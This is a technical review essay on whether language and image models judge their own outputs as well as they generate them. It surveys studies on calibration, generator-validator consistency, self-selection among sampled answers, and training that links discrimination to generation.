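*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an Anthropic paper, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format, meaning that their probabilities matched how often they were right. For open-ended questions, which have no list of options, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, called P(True). The results were encouraging across varied tasks and improved further when the model saw many of its own samples before judging one.

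Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, without seeing any particular answer. This ability partly generalised to new kinds of task, though the predictions were less well calibrated there. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint towards solving a maths problem.

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which of its answers to a question is right. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones. If it gives every answer to an easy question a probability of 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated, and a user can tell which questions to look up elsewhere. But if it writes ten different answers to one hard question, all ten get 0.3, so the estimates don't help pick the right one. P(IK) can't help with that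 choice, because it doesn't depend on the answer. P(True) could, but good calibration doesn't show that it does. The Volvo example from Gekhman and colleagues tested this harder ability to choose among answers, since all of them were to the same question.

### "7+8=15, True or False"

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but answered "False" when asked "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model accepts its own answer when asked to check it.

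A model that accepts every answer would always count as consistent, so they changed the test in two ways. In some tasks, they asked the model for either a correct or an incorrect answer. It counted as consistent if it later accepted an answer it had been asked to make correct, or rejected one it had been asked to make incorrect. In other tasks, the model chose between two options in random order, such as a sentence and its own funnier version of it. Random guessing gives 50% consistency in both designs.

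| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% | 67.7% | 53.9% |
| Changing one number in a sum to reach a target | 62.0% | 66.0% | 50.2% |
| Writing in line with a persona's beliefs | 52.0% | 79.6% | 49.0% |
| Factual questions | 95.3% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting a text in a given style | 94.3% | 92.6% | 74.6% |
| Average | 75.8% | 79.1% | 59.9% |

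GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, slightly less often than the older GPT-3.5, and its consistency on the persona task was close to chance. Alpaca's average also includes a sixth task, on harmful questions.

When the two replies disagree, either could be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model is prompted to write a text by an advocate of gun control about the benefits of the Second Amendment. Its text begins "The right to bear arms is critical", and it then judges that an advocate of the Second Amendment is the more likely author. The replies count as inconsistent, but the judgement is sensible and the mistake was in the generated text.

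Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the inconsistency through training. They collected answers and verdicts from Alpaca-30B, an open model, kept only the pairs in which the two agreed, and trained the model on those. They then repeated this with data from the improved model. The method needs no human labels. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%. They also report gains of 16% in the quality of the answers and 6.3% in the accuracy of the verdicts, though these figures are 14% and 6.5% in the paper's introduction. They argue that the method works because an answer is more likely to be right if the generator and validator agree on it.

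### A hundred answers

Whether agreement makes an answer more likely to be right depends on how good the judge is. In an example with invented numbers, two models write the same 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. We then show each model its answers one at a time and ask whether each is right.

| | Written | Model A accepts | Model A rejects | Model B accepts | Model B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
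| Right answers | 60 | 57 | 3 | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 38 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 5 | 62 | 38 |

Model A is consistent 95% of the time and model B only 62%. Yet A judges just 59 answers correctly (it accepts 57 right ones and rejects 2 wrong ones), while B judges 86 correctly. Of the 95 answers A accepts, 57 are right, which is 60%, the same share as before checking. Of the 62 B accepts, 54 are right, or 87%. Training on accepted answers would therefore give B much cleaner data, while A's data would have the same proportion of errors as before.

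In general, let a be the share of answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

consistency = a·h + (1 − a)·f

accuracy of the verdicts = a·h + (1 − a)·(1 − f)

Accepting a wrong answer raises consistency and lowers accuracy. A perfect judge accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so its consistency equals a, which is 60% in the example. If a model's consistency is higher than the accuracy of its answers, it must be accepting some of its own errors. Model A accepts at least 95 − 60 = 35 of them.

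Randomising the test, as Li and colleagues did, catches a model that always answers yes, but not one that makes the same mistake twice. For factual questions, they ask the model for one correct and one misleading answer, and later ask it to pick the correct one. A model that wrongly attributes the Volvo B58 to BMW could give BMW as the correct answer and Volvo as the misleading one, then pick BMW, which would be consistent but wrong. Agreement between the two replies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because both replies come from the same network and the same training data.

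### The generative AI paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that if a person and a model generate equally well on a task, the person will show clearly better understanding of it. This compares models with people; it doesn't claim that models write better than they judge on an absolute scale. The researchers tested the hypothesis in two ways.

In the selective test, a model does the same task once by writing and once by multiple choice. One item says that Austin had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink, and asks why he did this. The model wrote, reasonably, that he wanted to relax, but in the multiple-choice version it picked "Go to the bar" over "Settle down" and "Order a drink". West and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets of dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension, common sense and inference, and crowd workers judged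 the written answers. At least one of the models wrote better than people but chose worse on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7.

The gap widened as the wrong options became more plausible. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% when the wrong summaries came from unrelated articles and 19% when they contained subtle errors. People did well in both conditions. However, a person had written the right summary, while West and colleagues produced the subtly wrong ones by altering facts in the article and having GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4 was therefore choosing between someone else's writing and its own. Crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, citing their style and detail. Some of the drop in GPT-4's accuracy may come from a preference for that style rather than a failure to find the error.

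In the interrogative test, the model answers questions about a text it has just written. For example, it might write an article to fit a given summary and then have to pick the summary that best fits its article. West and colleagues used only texts that people had approved. Both models made frequent errors and answered less accurately than people did. In an informal example, GPT-4 wrote about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, and then said that the story mentions only one design. Another informal example is less convincing. GPT-4 was marked wrong for saying that the friends put in the plumbing after the walls, because builders usually put it in first, but the story doesn't make the order clear.

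The result reversed when the task had exact rules. GPT-4 had trouble writing a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. But the 2023 version of *The Generative AI Paradox* reports in an appendix that, on such tasks, GPT-4 was often better at telling whether its own text met the constraint than at meeting it. We'd expect this if judging is easiest where a short check exists.

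West and colleagues also report that discrimination was more tightly linked to generation in people than in GPT-4. They plotted each dataset's discrimination score against its generation score, and the human scores rose together more steeply. This link is across datasets, and different people did the writing and the judging, so it doesn't imply that people who write better also judge better. The human generation score is the share of the datasets' human-written answers that crowd workers found acceptable, and the human discrimination score is how often crowd workers picked those same answers from a list. If a dataset contains bad reference answers, both scores fall. GPT-4's scores don't have this overlap, because its generation score depends on its own answers. I expect the overlap alone to make the human link look tighter, but we can't tell by how much from the published scores.

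The image tests are open to a different objection, because West and colleagues generated pictures with Midjourney but tested understanding with other models, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. In the hardest version, the judge sees a caption and two pictures generated from it, one of which has a subtle mistake, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Source of the captions | Midjourney draws a fitting picture | People choose the right picture | OpenCLIP chooses the right picture |
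|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 86% | 63% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 99% | 71% |
| T2I-CompBench | 71% | 94% | 69% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 69% |

No model in this table both draws and judges, so the table can't show that a generator fails to recognise what it can draw. West and colleagues reply that their hypothesis allows for two different models. They also point out that image generators understand pictures less well than models built for the purpose, so using OpenCLIP makes the comparison more favourable to machines. That is a fair defence of a claim about AI in general in 2023, when machines had advanced further in drawing than in recognising. But to find out whether discrimination tracks generation, researchers need both scores from the same model. West and colleagues also assumed that Midjourney draws better than the average person, without measuring how well people draw.

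### Putting both abilities on one scale

Another weakness of the selective test is that the right option may be an answer the model would never have written, so the test reveals little about whether the model can tell its own good answers from its bad ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model write several answers to a question. The generation score is the score of one of these answers picked at random, and the discrimination score is the score of the answer the model picks as the best. Both scores use the same metric, and the difference between them is closely related to the generation-verification gap.

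Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and one is right. A random pick is right 25% of the time, and a perfect judge is right every time. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every pick gets the same result, so a perfect judge does no better than a random pick.

The table gives the generation score followed by the discrimination score for four of Meta's LLaMA models, before any training to follow instructions.

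| Task | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-2 70B | LLaMA-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 9.2 → 8.6 | 38.6 → 35.0 | 44.0 → 46.2 | 77.7 → 78.8 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 37.1 → 20.2 | 45.4 → 43.1 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 64.2 → 65.3 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 30.5 → 25.8 | 27.2 → 27.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 | 36.8 → 37.6 |
| Following instructions (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 3.34 → 3.25 | 5.47 → 5.53 | 4.87 → 4.75 | 6.32 → 6.46 |

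Jiang and colleagues ran 56 such experiments, with models up to GPT-4 Turbo. In 54 of them, the model's own choice was not significantly better than a random one. The exceptions were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5, both on TriviaQA. Adding more examples to the prompt, or examples with worked reasoning, didn't change this result.

A difference of zero on this scale means that the model chose among the candidates no better than chance, which is a worse result than judging about as well as it writes. LLaMA-2 7B did much worse than chance on TriviaQA. Part of the reason could be that replies in the wrong format received the worst candidate's score. But such replies were often under 5% of the total, which is too few to explain a 17-point drop unless this model was unusual.

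However, the 54 failures to find a significant gain do not show that there is none. Jiang and colleagues kept the sampling temperature fairly low so that all the answers would be probable, but this also makes the answers similar, which leaves little to choose between. In the table, the two 70B models gained in seven of eight comparisons, while the two small models lost in six of eight. The gains are tiny, but the pattern by size is in the direction that Kadavath and colleagues would have predicted.

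### Are better judges better writers?

The discussion so far has been about whether a model can judge its own answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, asked whether models that write better also judge better. They call this generation-evaluation consistency. It is largely unrelated to generator-validator consistency, despite the similar name, because it is a correlation between two rankings of models and can be perfect even if every model rejects half of its own answers.

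Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for answer quality. They ranked 15 models as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to an older GPT-4's, and as judges by how often they agreed with GPT-4o on which of two answers was better, after correcting for chance. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.84 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and 0.97 on the more technical Arena-Hard.

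These figures exclude every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped, which was more than half of the pairs in both sets. With all pairs included, the correlations drop to 0.74 and 0.79. They were also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because a weaker model gives noisier verdicts. But because GPT-4o marks both tests, a model with similar preferences gets credit on both. When Liu and colleagues turned the judging test into a benchmark, the version marked by GPT-4o ranked an earlier GPT-4o second among 23 models, and the version marked by Claude ranked a Claude model first.

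The benchmark's scores can also be compared with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers. Skill at judging correlated with those rankings at 0.86 or 0.89, depending on who did the marking. IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys simple formatting instructions and involves no judgement of quality, correlated at 0.92. Models that judge better therefore tend to write better, but so do models that follow formatting instructions better, probably because stronger models are better at most things.

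Individual models can depart far from the trend. Chatbot Arena's voters ranked Llama 3 8B slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Llama 3 8B agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts barely more than would be expected by chance. It scored 6 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27.

### Predicting a model's future from its judgements

A base model, which has only been pretrained, is bad at following instructions, so its answers are a poor guide to how good it will be after further training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) took up Liu and colleagues' idea in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* and asked whether a base model's ability to discriminate could better predict its performance after that training. If so, developers could choose which model to train further without training them all.

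The dataset contains 28,683 pairs of answers to medical, legal, financial, writing and instruction-following prompts. For each pair, Gemini 3 Pro wrote one answer that met every item on a checklist, then another of similar length that failed one to five items. GPT-4.1 checked both. In a sample of 100 pairs, human reviewers agreed with the labels 92% of the time. A base model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher probability.

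Across 16 base models, with between 4 billion and a trillion parameters, these scores correlated at more than 0.90 with the performance of the finished versions on the matching benchmarks. MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, predicted performance on the medical benchmark only weakly. Li, Ma and colleagues then trained three of the models themselves on medical prompts:

| Base model | Average score before training | Place after training |
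|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.9% | 1st |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.5% | 2nd |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 3rd |

The smaller Qwen3-4B overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as its score had predicted. This is a success for the method, although three models would finish in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

Size could also explain much of this correlation, since bigger models tended to score higher before training. It can't explain why Qwen3-4B beat Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3 is the newer series, and better pretraining could have improved both abilities.

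It is also unclear whether the score measures only judgement. The paper defines it as a likelihood readout, but also describes presenting the two answers as options A and B after two solved examples, which is closer to prompted judgement. Some small models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, even on the easiest pairs, perhaps because they couldn't handle the task's format. If so, the score partly measures how well a base model already follows instructions, and it would be no surprise if that predicted how well the finished model does.

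### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

The most recent of these studies, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026), returns to testing single models on their own answers. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,951 test instances and 491 concepts, such as "myocardial infarction" or "Bayes' rule". In each instance, the model is asked to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether the result has it. For example, it might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then try to answer the new question.

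Some of the twelve tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig rescale the agreement rate C with the rate p that chance would produce:

adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

Zero then means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, a raw rate of 90% becomes 0.80. These are averages over the ten models for some of the tests:

| What the model wrote and then had to recognise | Adjusted agreement |
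|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with a wrong reason | 0.79 |
| An invalid example of a concept | 0.67 |
| A right answer with a right reason | 0.66 |
| A right answer with a wrong reason | 0.58 |
| A question whose answer is "none of the above" | 0.40 |
| A right answer with an incomplete reason | −0.08 |

Models still disagreed with themselves fairly often three years after the "7+8" example, though the tests differ too much to compare the results directly with GPT-4's 76%. Some of this disagreement is noise. When Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 instances five times each, about 92% of the runs matched the most common result for that instance.

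They then compared agreement with accuracy, using a collection of physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in clinical cases. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated these mistakes. After they adjusted for scores on an ordinary medical exam, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. They estimated that a 0.2 higher adjusted agreement is associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

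The hundred answers above show how this can happen, since a model becomes more consistent when it accepts its own errors. But the evidence is weaker than 440 pairs of models and concepts might suggest, because the association holds only between models, and there were only ten. Individual models did not make significantly more mistakes on the concepts they handled more consistently. Accounting for the relationship between results from the same model also raises the p-value from below one in a million to 0.036. The result doesn't imply that making a model more consistent would make it less accurate. Li and colleagues reported that Alpaca's answers improved when they trained it to be more consistent.

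The association shrinks substantially without the test with incomplete reasons. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare this test to a common failure in triage, where a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out a safety warning or the signs that should send a patient to hospital. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to answer yes, since a model with that tendency would approve its own advice whether or not it included the warning.

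## Does training a model to discriminate improve what it generates?

A correlation across models can't show whether one ability affects the other. To find out, researchers have to train one ability and measure the other, ideally alongside a control trained on the same data with a different objective. In the image experiments below, alignment means how well an image matches its text. The language-model experiments test whether answers are correct and follow instructions, which is one part of alignment with human intentions.

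### Teaching Stable Diffusion to match and locate

Qu and colleagues' method, Discriminative Probing and Tuning, first trains a probe on a frozen image generator, then changes the generator to make the probe more accurate.

1. Mix noise into a photograph, pass it through Stable Diffusion's denoising network, and copy the activations from one block of the network.
2. Feed the activations to an adapter, a small transformer that turns them into 110 vectors. Ten are for matching pictures with captions and 100 are for locating objects.
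3. For matching, compare the ten vectors with CLIP's embedding of a caption, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The highest cosine similarity is the score s. Training raises the score of the right pair relative to wrong pairs.
4. For locating, give the adapter a phrase that describes one object in the photograph. Training penalises it for choosing the wrong object or drawing the box around it in the wrong place.
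5. Once the adapter works, add LoRA matrices to the generator and continue training on the same two tasks. LoRA adds a few trainable weights to a network and leaves the original ones frozen. Here they go into the layers that combine the picture with the prompt.

For a caption and a batch of pictures, the matching loss is the negative logarithm of

exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ)

where s is the score of the right picture, the sum runs over every picture in the batch, and τ starts at 0.07. If the right picture scores 0.30 and a single wrong one 0.25, this fraction is about 0.67. A small τ therefore turns slight differences in similarity into strong preferences. A similar term covers choosing the caption for a picture.

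This training includes no denoising or drawing, so any improvement in the generator's pictures must come from what the LoRA weights learned from matching and locating.

Qu and colleagues also use the adapter to guide the drawing itself, a method they call self-correction. At each denoising step, they calculate how small changes to the unfinished picture z would affect its matching score s, then replace z with z + η·∂s/∂z, where η is usually 0.5.

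The training data were about 83,000 photographs with five captions each, and about 321,000 phrases that pick out objects in some of those photographs. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Test | Original | After tuning | With self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| T2I-CompBench: colour | 48.2 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| T2I-CompBench: texture | 46.8 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
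| T2I-CompBench: shape | 40.5 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| T2I-CompBench: spatial relations | 16.9 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| T2I-CompBench: other relations | 30.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| T2I-CompBench: complex prompts | 30.0 | 32.4 | 32.5 |

In TIFA, a separate model answers questions about each picture, such as whether it contains a requested object. Qu and colleagues report only automatic scores, with no ratings by people.

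Colour and texture improved most. Spatial relations improved much less, and other methods do better on them. Tuning raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's spatial score from 10.6 to 14.6, but LayoutGPT, which uses a language model to plan where objects go before drawing the image, scored 35.1. Self-correction adds little to most scores, and because it uses the adapter as a judge during image generation, its gains don't show that the generator itself has learned more.

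### What caused the improvement?

Further training on captioned photographs might have helped whatever the objective was. To check this, Qu and colleagues' appendix includes a control tuned with Stable Diffusion's ordinary denoising loss. They don't specify its data, but it presumably used the same photographs. They also tried matching and locating separately. The table gives scores from BLIP-2, a separate model that rates how well each picture fits its prompt. The familiar prompts resemble the training captions, and the unfamiliar ones combine two objects in a fixed template.

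| Tuning of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 85.5 |
| Denoising | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| Matching | 74.8 | 86.2 |
| Locating | 79.2 | 90.6 |
| Matching and locating | 78.6 | 90.7 |
| Matching, locating and denoising | 79.2 | 90.4 |

On familiar prompts, the control achieved about half of the full method's gain, or about two thirds for Stable Diffusion 1.4. On unfamiliar prompts, the full method gained more than five points with both generators, while the control gained almost nothing with the older one and got slightly worse with the newer one. So the training objective seems to matter.

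However, nearly all of the benefit came from training the model to locate objects. Matching, which trains the model to tell similar pictures apart, was closer to Qu and colleagues' original argument. On its own, it helped less than ordinary denoising on familiar prompts and only slightly on unfamiliar ones.

Drawing improved after tuning, but matching accuracy did not. It was 38.5% both with the generator frozen and in the tuned version that Qu and colleagues selected for its drawing. Accuracy at locating objects did rise, for example from 48.8% to 52.7% on one test.

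The locating task also supplies information that the control lacked, because people had marked each described object with a box. These labels could teach the generator to match each word to the right part of the picture, which would help explain why colours and textures appeared on the right objects more often. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the discriminative objective would require another control, such as a generator trained to draw objects inside the same boxes.

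Another result suggests that image quality doesn't simply follow discrimination. As Qu and colleagues attached the adapter to later blocks of the network, the tuned generator produced better images, but discrimination first improved and then got worse. They suggest that training from a later block changes more of the generator's layers. If so, the images improved because more of the network could change, even where the probe was less accurate.

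The two abilities also peaked at different times. Qu and colleagues write that generation levelled off at about 8,000 steps, when locating could still improve, but their appendix shows generation peaking near step 700 and then declining. The step counts may differ because each update used gradients from eight steps. A version selected for its accuracy at locating, rather than for generation, scored 63.5% on the test where the published generator scored 52.7%.

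Qu and colleagues used the same version of CLIP to select the difficult wrong captions and pictures for training and to compute one of the evaluation scores. They also used CLIP scores to choose which version of the generator to keep. The CLIP results are therefore weaker evidence than the BLIP-2 and TIFA results. And since the adapter learns to match pictures to CLIP's embeddings, some of what the generator learned may come from CLIP rather than from an ability it already had.

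Qu and colleagues also used their data to retrain a rival method, which teaches the generator to predict noise more accurately with the right caption than with a wrong one. The method lowered the colour score from 48.2 to 46.5 and raised TIFA only to 82.0. But it raised matching accuracy by less than two points, so this result is weak evidence of what a large improvement in discrimination would do.

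### Making a language model agree with itself

Researchers can train a language model's answer probabilities directly on its verdicts, or its verdicts on its probabilities. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) did both in *RankAlign*, aiming to make the two agree for every candidate answer, including those the model would seldom write. The two can disagree. For example, Gemma 2 2B gave "fruit" as the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

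RankAlign trains a model's verdicts to follow its generation. Given two question-answer pairs, if the model assigns a higher probability to the answer in one pair when generating, training raises the probability that it says "Yes" to that pair, relative to the other, when judging. The reverse version trains generation to follow the verdicts, so it is the better test of whether discrimination can improve generation.

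The table shows how highly Gemma 2 2B ranked the correct answers among all possible next tokens. Each score is 100 times the average of 1/rank, so a single correct answer that always ranked first would score 100.

| Task | Original | Verdicts follow generation | Generation follows verdicts | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 19.4 | 22.1 | 43.1 | 72.7 |
| Finding a synonym | 17.9 | 0.02 | 19.2 | 32.5 |
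| Predicting the next word | 79.0 | 52.9 | 68.8 | 83.5 |
| Trivia questions | 52.8 | 9.6 | 17.0 | 59.3 |

Making the verdicts follow generation was the better way to make the model consistent. It raised the correlation between verdict and generation scores by an average of 31.8 points across tasks and models. But Gemma's correct answers fell far down the ranking on three of the four tasks, though the Llama models lost little on the last two. On trivia questions, the share of correct answers that Gemma accepted also fell, from 64% to 40%, so agreement can rise while both generation and discrimination get worse.

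Making generation follow the verdicts improved results a lot on categories, barely changed them on synonyms, and worsened them on the other two tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did best on all four, though it had the advantage of using labels that marked the correct answers. These results are weak evidence that making generation agree with discrimination improves generation.

### Correct answers that are unlikely to be said

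This training can do harm partly because a verdict measures whether an answer is correct, while a probability measures how likely the model is to produce it. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good judge accepts both, but a model asked for an example will say "helium" far more often. Similarly, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but the model has to divide its probability between them. Training that forces verdicts and probabilities to agree could teach the model to reject correct answers merely because they are rare.

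Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, propose a correction. Let p_V(y) be the model's probability that answer y is correct, and g(y) the probability that it would give y if y were correct. They assume an ideal model that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. The probability that it writes y is then

p_G(y) = p_V(y)·g(y)

Now ask the same model for a wrong answer. If h(y) is the probability that it would give y if y were wrong, the probability that it writes y is

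p_W(y) = (1 − p_V(y))·h(y)

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [p_G(y) / p_W(y)]·[h(y) / g(y)]

If a common word is equally common as a right or a wrong answer, h equals g and the last factor disappears. The ratio p_G/p_W then gives the odds that y is correct, with its frequency removed. Some invented numbers for the noble gases show the effect:

| Answer | p_V | g and h | p_G | p_W | p_G/p_W |
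|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.396 | 0.004 | 99 |
| Oganesson | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.00005 | 19 |
| Hydrogen (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.294 | 0.02 |

By probability alone, the wrong answer beats oganesson by about six to one. After the correction, oganesson is far ahead.

Real models only approximate this. A model asked for a wrong noble gas might name something absurd instead of a near miss like hydrogen, so h and g could differ a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also try a simpler correction, which replaces p_W with the probability of the answer without the question. It works like Krojer and colleagues' correction for image generators, which subtracted the noise error without a caption.

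Frequency correction helps even without training. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For Gemma 2 9B on instructions with checkable requirements, the simpler correction raised AUROC from 57.5% with plain probabilities to 81.0%. Part of the apparent disagreement between a model's answers and its verdicts therefore comes from comparing them using uncorrected probabilities.

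Rodriguez and colleagues' training method, FLORA, applies the correction to pairs of answers to the same question. If s is the corrected score, and the model's own verdicts favour y⁺ over y⁻, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Further terms train the model on answers with known labels. The table gives AUROC after training, with frequency correction applied to every method during testing.

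| Task and model | Untrained | Fine-tuning on labels | RankAlign | FLORA, no-question correction | FLORA, wrong-answer correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 85.1 | 60.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3.5 9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
| Coding, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Coding, Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |
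| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 88.2 |

The better version of FLORA beat fine-tuning on labels in five of the six settings, so the model's verdicts seem to help beyond what the labels provide. But the choice of correction matters a great deal. In the instruction test, which had only 20 prompts, the wrong-answer version left both models worse than before training.

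The coding gains may come from models learning to favour capital letters. Rodriguez and colleagues changed the variable names in every correct program to capitals to make those programs less probable, so a model could learn to favour them without getting any better at recognising correct code. Fine-tuning on labels would teach a model the same clue, and Qwen scored 94.1% when trained that way.

A more basic problem is that AUROC doesn't measure generation quality. Rodriguez and colleagues call it generator performance because it is based on the probabilities the model uses to write, but here the model only scores a fixed list of answers that mostly came from other models. FLORA therefore shows that training on prompted judgement can improve another measure of discrimination, the likelihood readout. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any effect on the answers the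 model would give.

### Raising good answers above bad ones

Other training methods use a discriminative objective without relying on the model's verdicts. In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of good answers but doesn't directly lower the probability of bad ones. A model trained to write "The bigger number between 9.11 and 9.9 is 9.9" may still be likely to answer 9.11, because the right and wrong sentences are identical until the last few characters.

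Let P(y) be the probability the model gives the good answer. Guo and colleagues minimise

−log P(y) + τ log Σ P(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum covers all possible answers, including the good one. At τ = 1 the probabilities add up to 1, so the second term is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As τ approaches zero, the second term approaches the log-probability of the most likely answer. If the good answer has a probability of 0.40 and a bad one 0.50, the loss is then log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. It falls to zero as soon as the good answer becomes the most likely. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing until the good answer had a probability of 1.

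Nobody can add up all possible answers, so Guo and colleagues estimate the sum from answers the original model writes when given a prompt that encourages bad ones. They report that the method consistently beats ordinary fine-tuning and roughly matches or beats fine-tuning followed by training on preferences. The method needs no human labels beyond the good answers, so the comparison of objectives is fairly clean. But the training acts directly on the model's probabilities of writing each answer, so the result doesn't show that a model that became better at judging answers would then write better ones.

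*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It reports that training a model to verify its own solutions also made it better at solving problems, but training it to solve problems did not similarly improve its verification. On this evidence, the causal link for reasoning problems runs mainly from discrimination to generation, the direction that Qu and colleagues needed.

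### Learning both tasks at once

Unified multimodal models take in and produce both text and pictures. Developers train them to draw and to "understand" pictures, which usually means describing pictures or answering questions about them. This understanding is broader than discrimination, because writing a caption is a form of generation. But researchers can compare training on both tasks with training on each alone.

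In the controlled studies that *UMM-JEPA* (2026) reviews, training on understanding helped generation, but additional training on generation did not consistently help understanding. In *UniICL* (2026), which tests learning from examples in the prompt, training only on understanding improved generation by 3.6% on average but weakened some generation skills. Training only on generation improved understanding by 2.1% on average but lowered performance on learning new concepts by 7.9%.

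The model's design can reverse the result. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained several models from the same small language model, varying which weights handled which data. In the table, "separate" means one model trained only to understand and another trained only to generate. GenEval2 measures how well images match their prompts, and HPSv3 predicts which images people would prefer.

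| Design | Training | Reading text and charts | Visual and spatial questions | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and pictures share all weights | Separate | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| Text and pictures share all weights | Joint | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Pictures have their own weights | Separate | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Pictures have their own weights | Joint | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
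| Only pictures being drawn have their own weights | Joint | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

When everything shared weights, joint training slightly improved understanding and made the pictures less appealing, but barely changed how well they matched the prompt. Joint training improved that match by six points when pictures had their own weights, but it harmed understanding. Wu and colleagues found that this training also brought the model's internal representations of pictures and captions closer together, which may be how learning to understand pictures helped the model generate them.

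The last design avoided both losses. Wu and colleagues don't list separately trained versions of it, but the generation-only model from the second design is a reasonable substitute because it handles text-to-image prompts in much the same way. That model scored 57.6 on GenEval2, while the last design scored 64.0. Some of the difference could come from an extra task, reconstructing partly hidden pictures, which made up an additional 20% of the training mixture.

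Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models*, studied when image understanding and image generation help each other. They used drawings of smartwatches with controlled time, weather and battery level, and photographs of faces with labelled features. Most models trained on both tasks beat models trained on one, especially when they represented input and output images in the same way.

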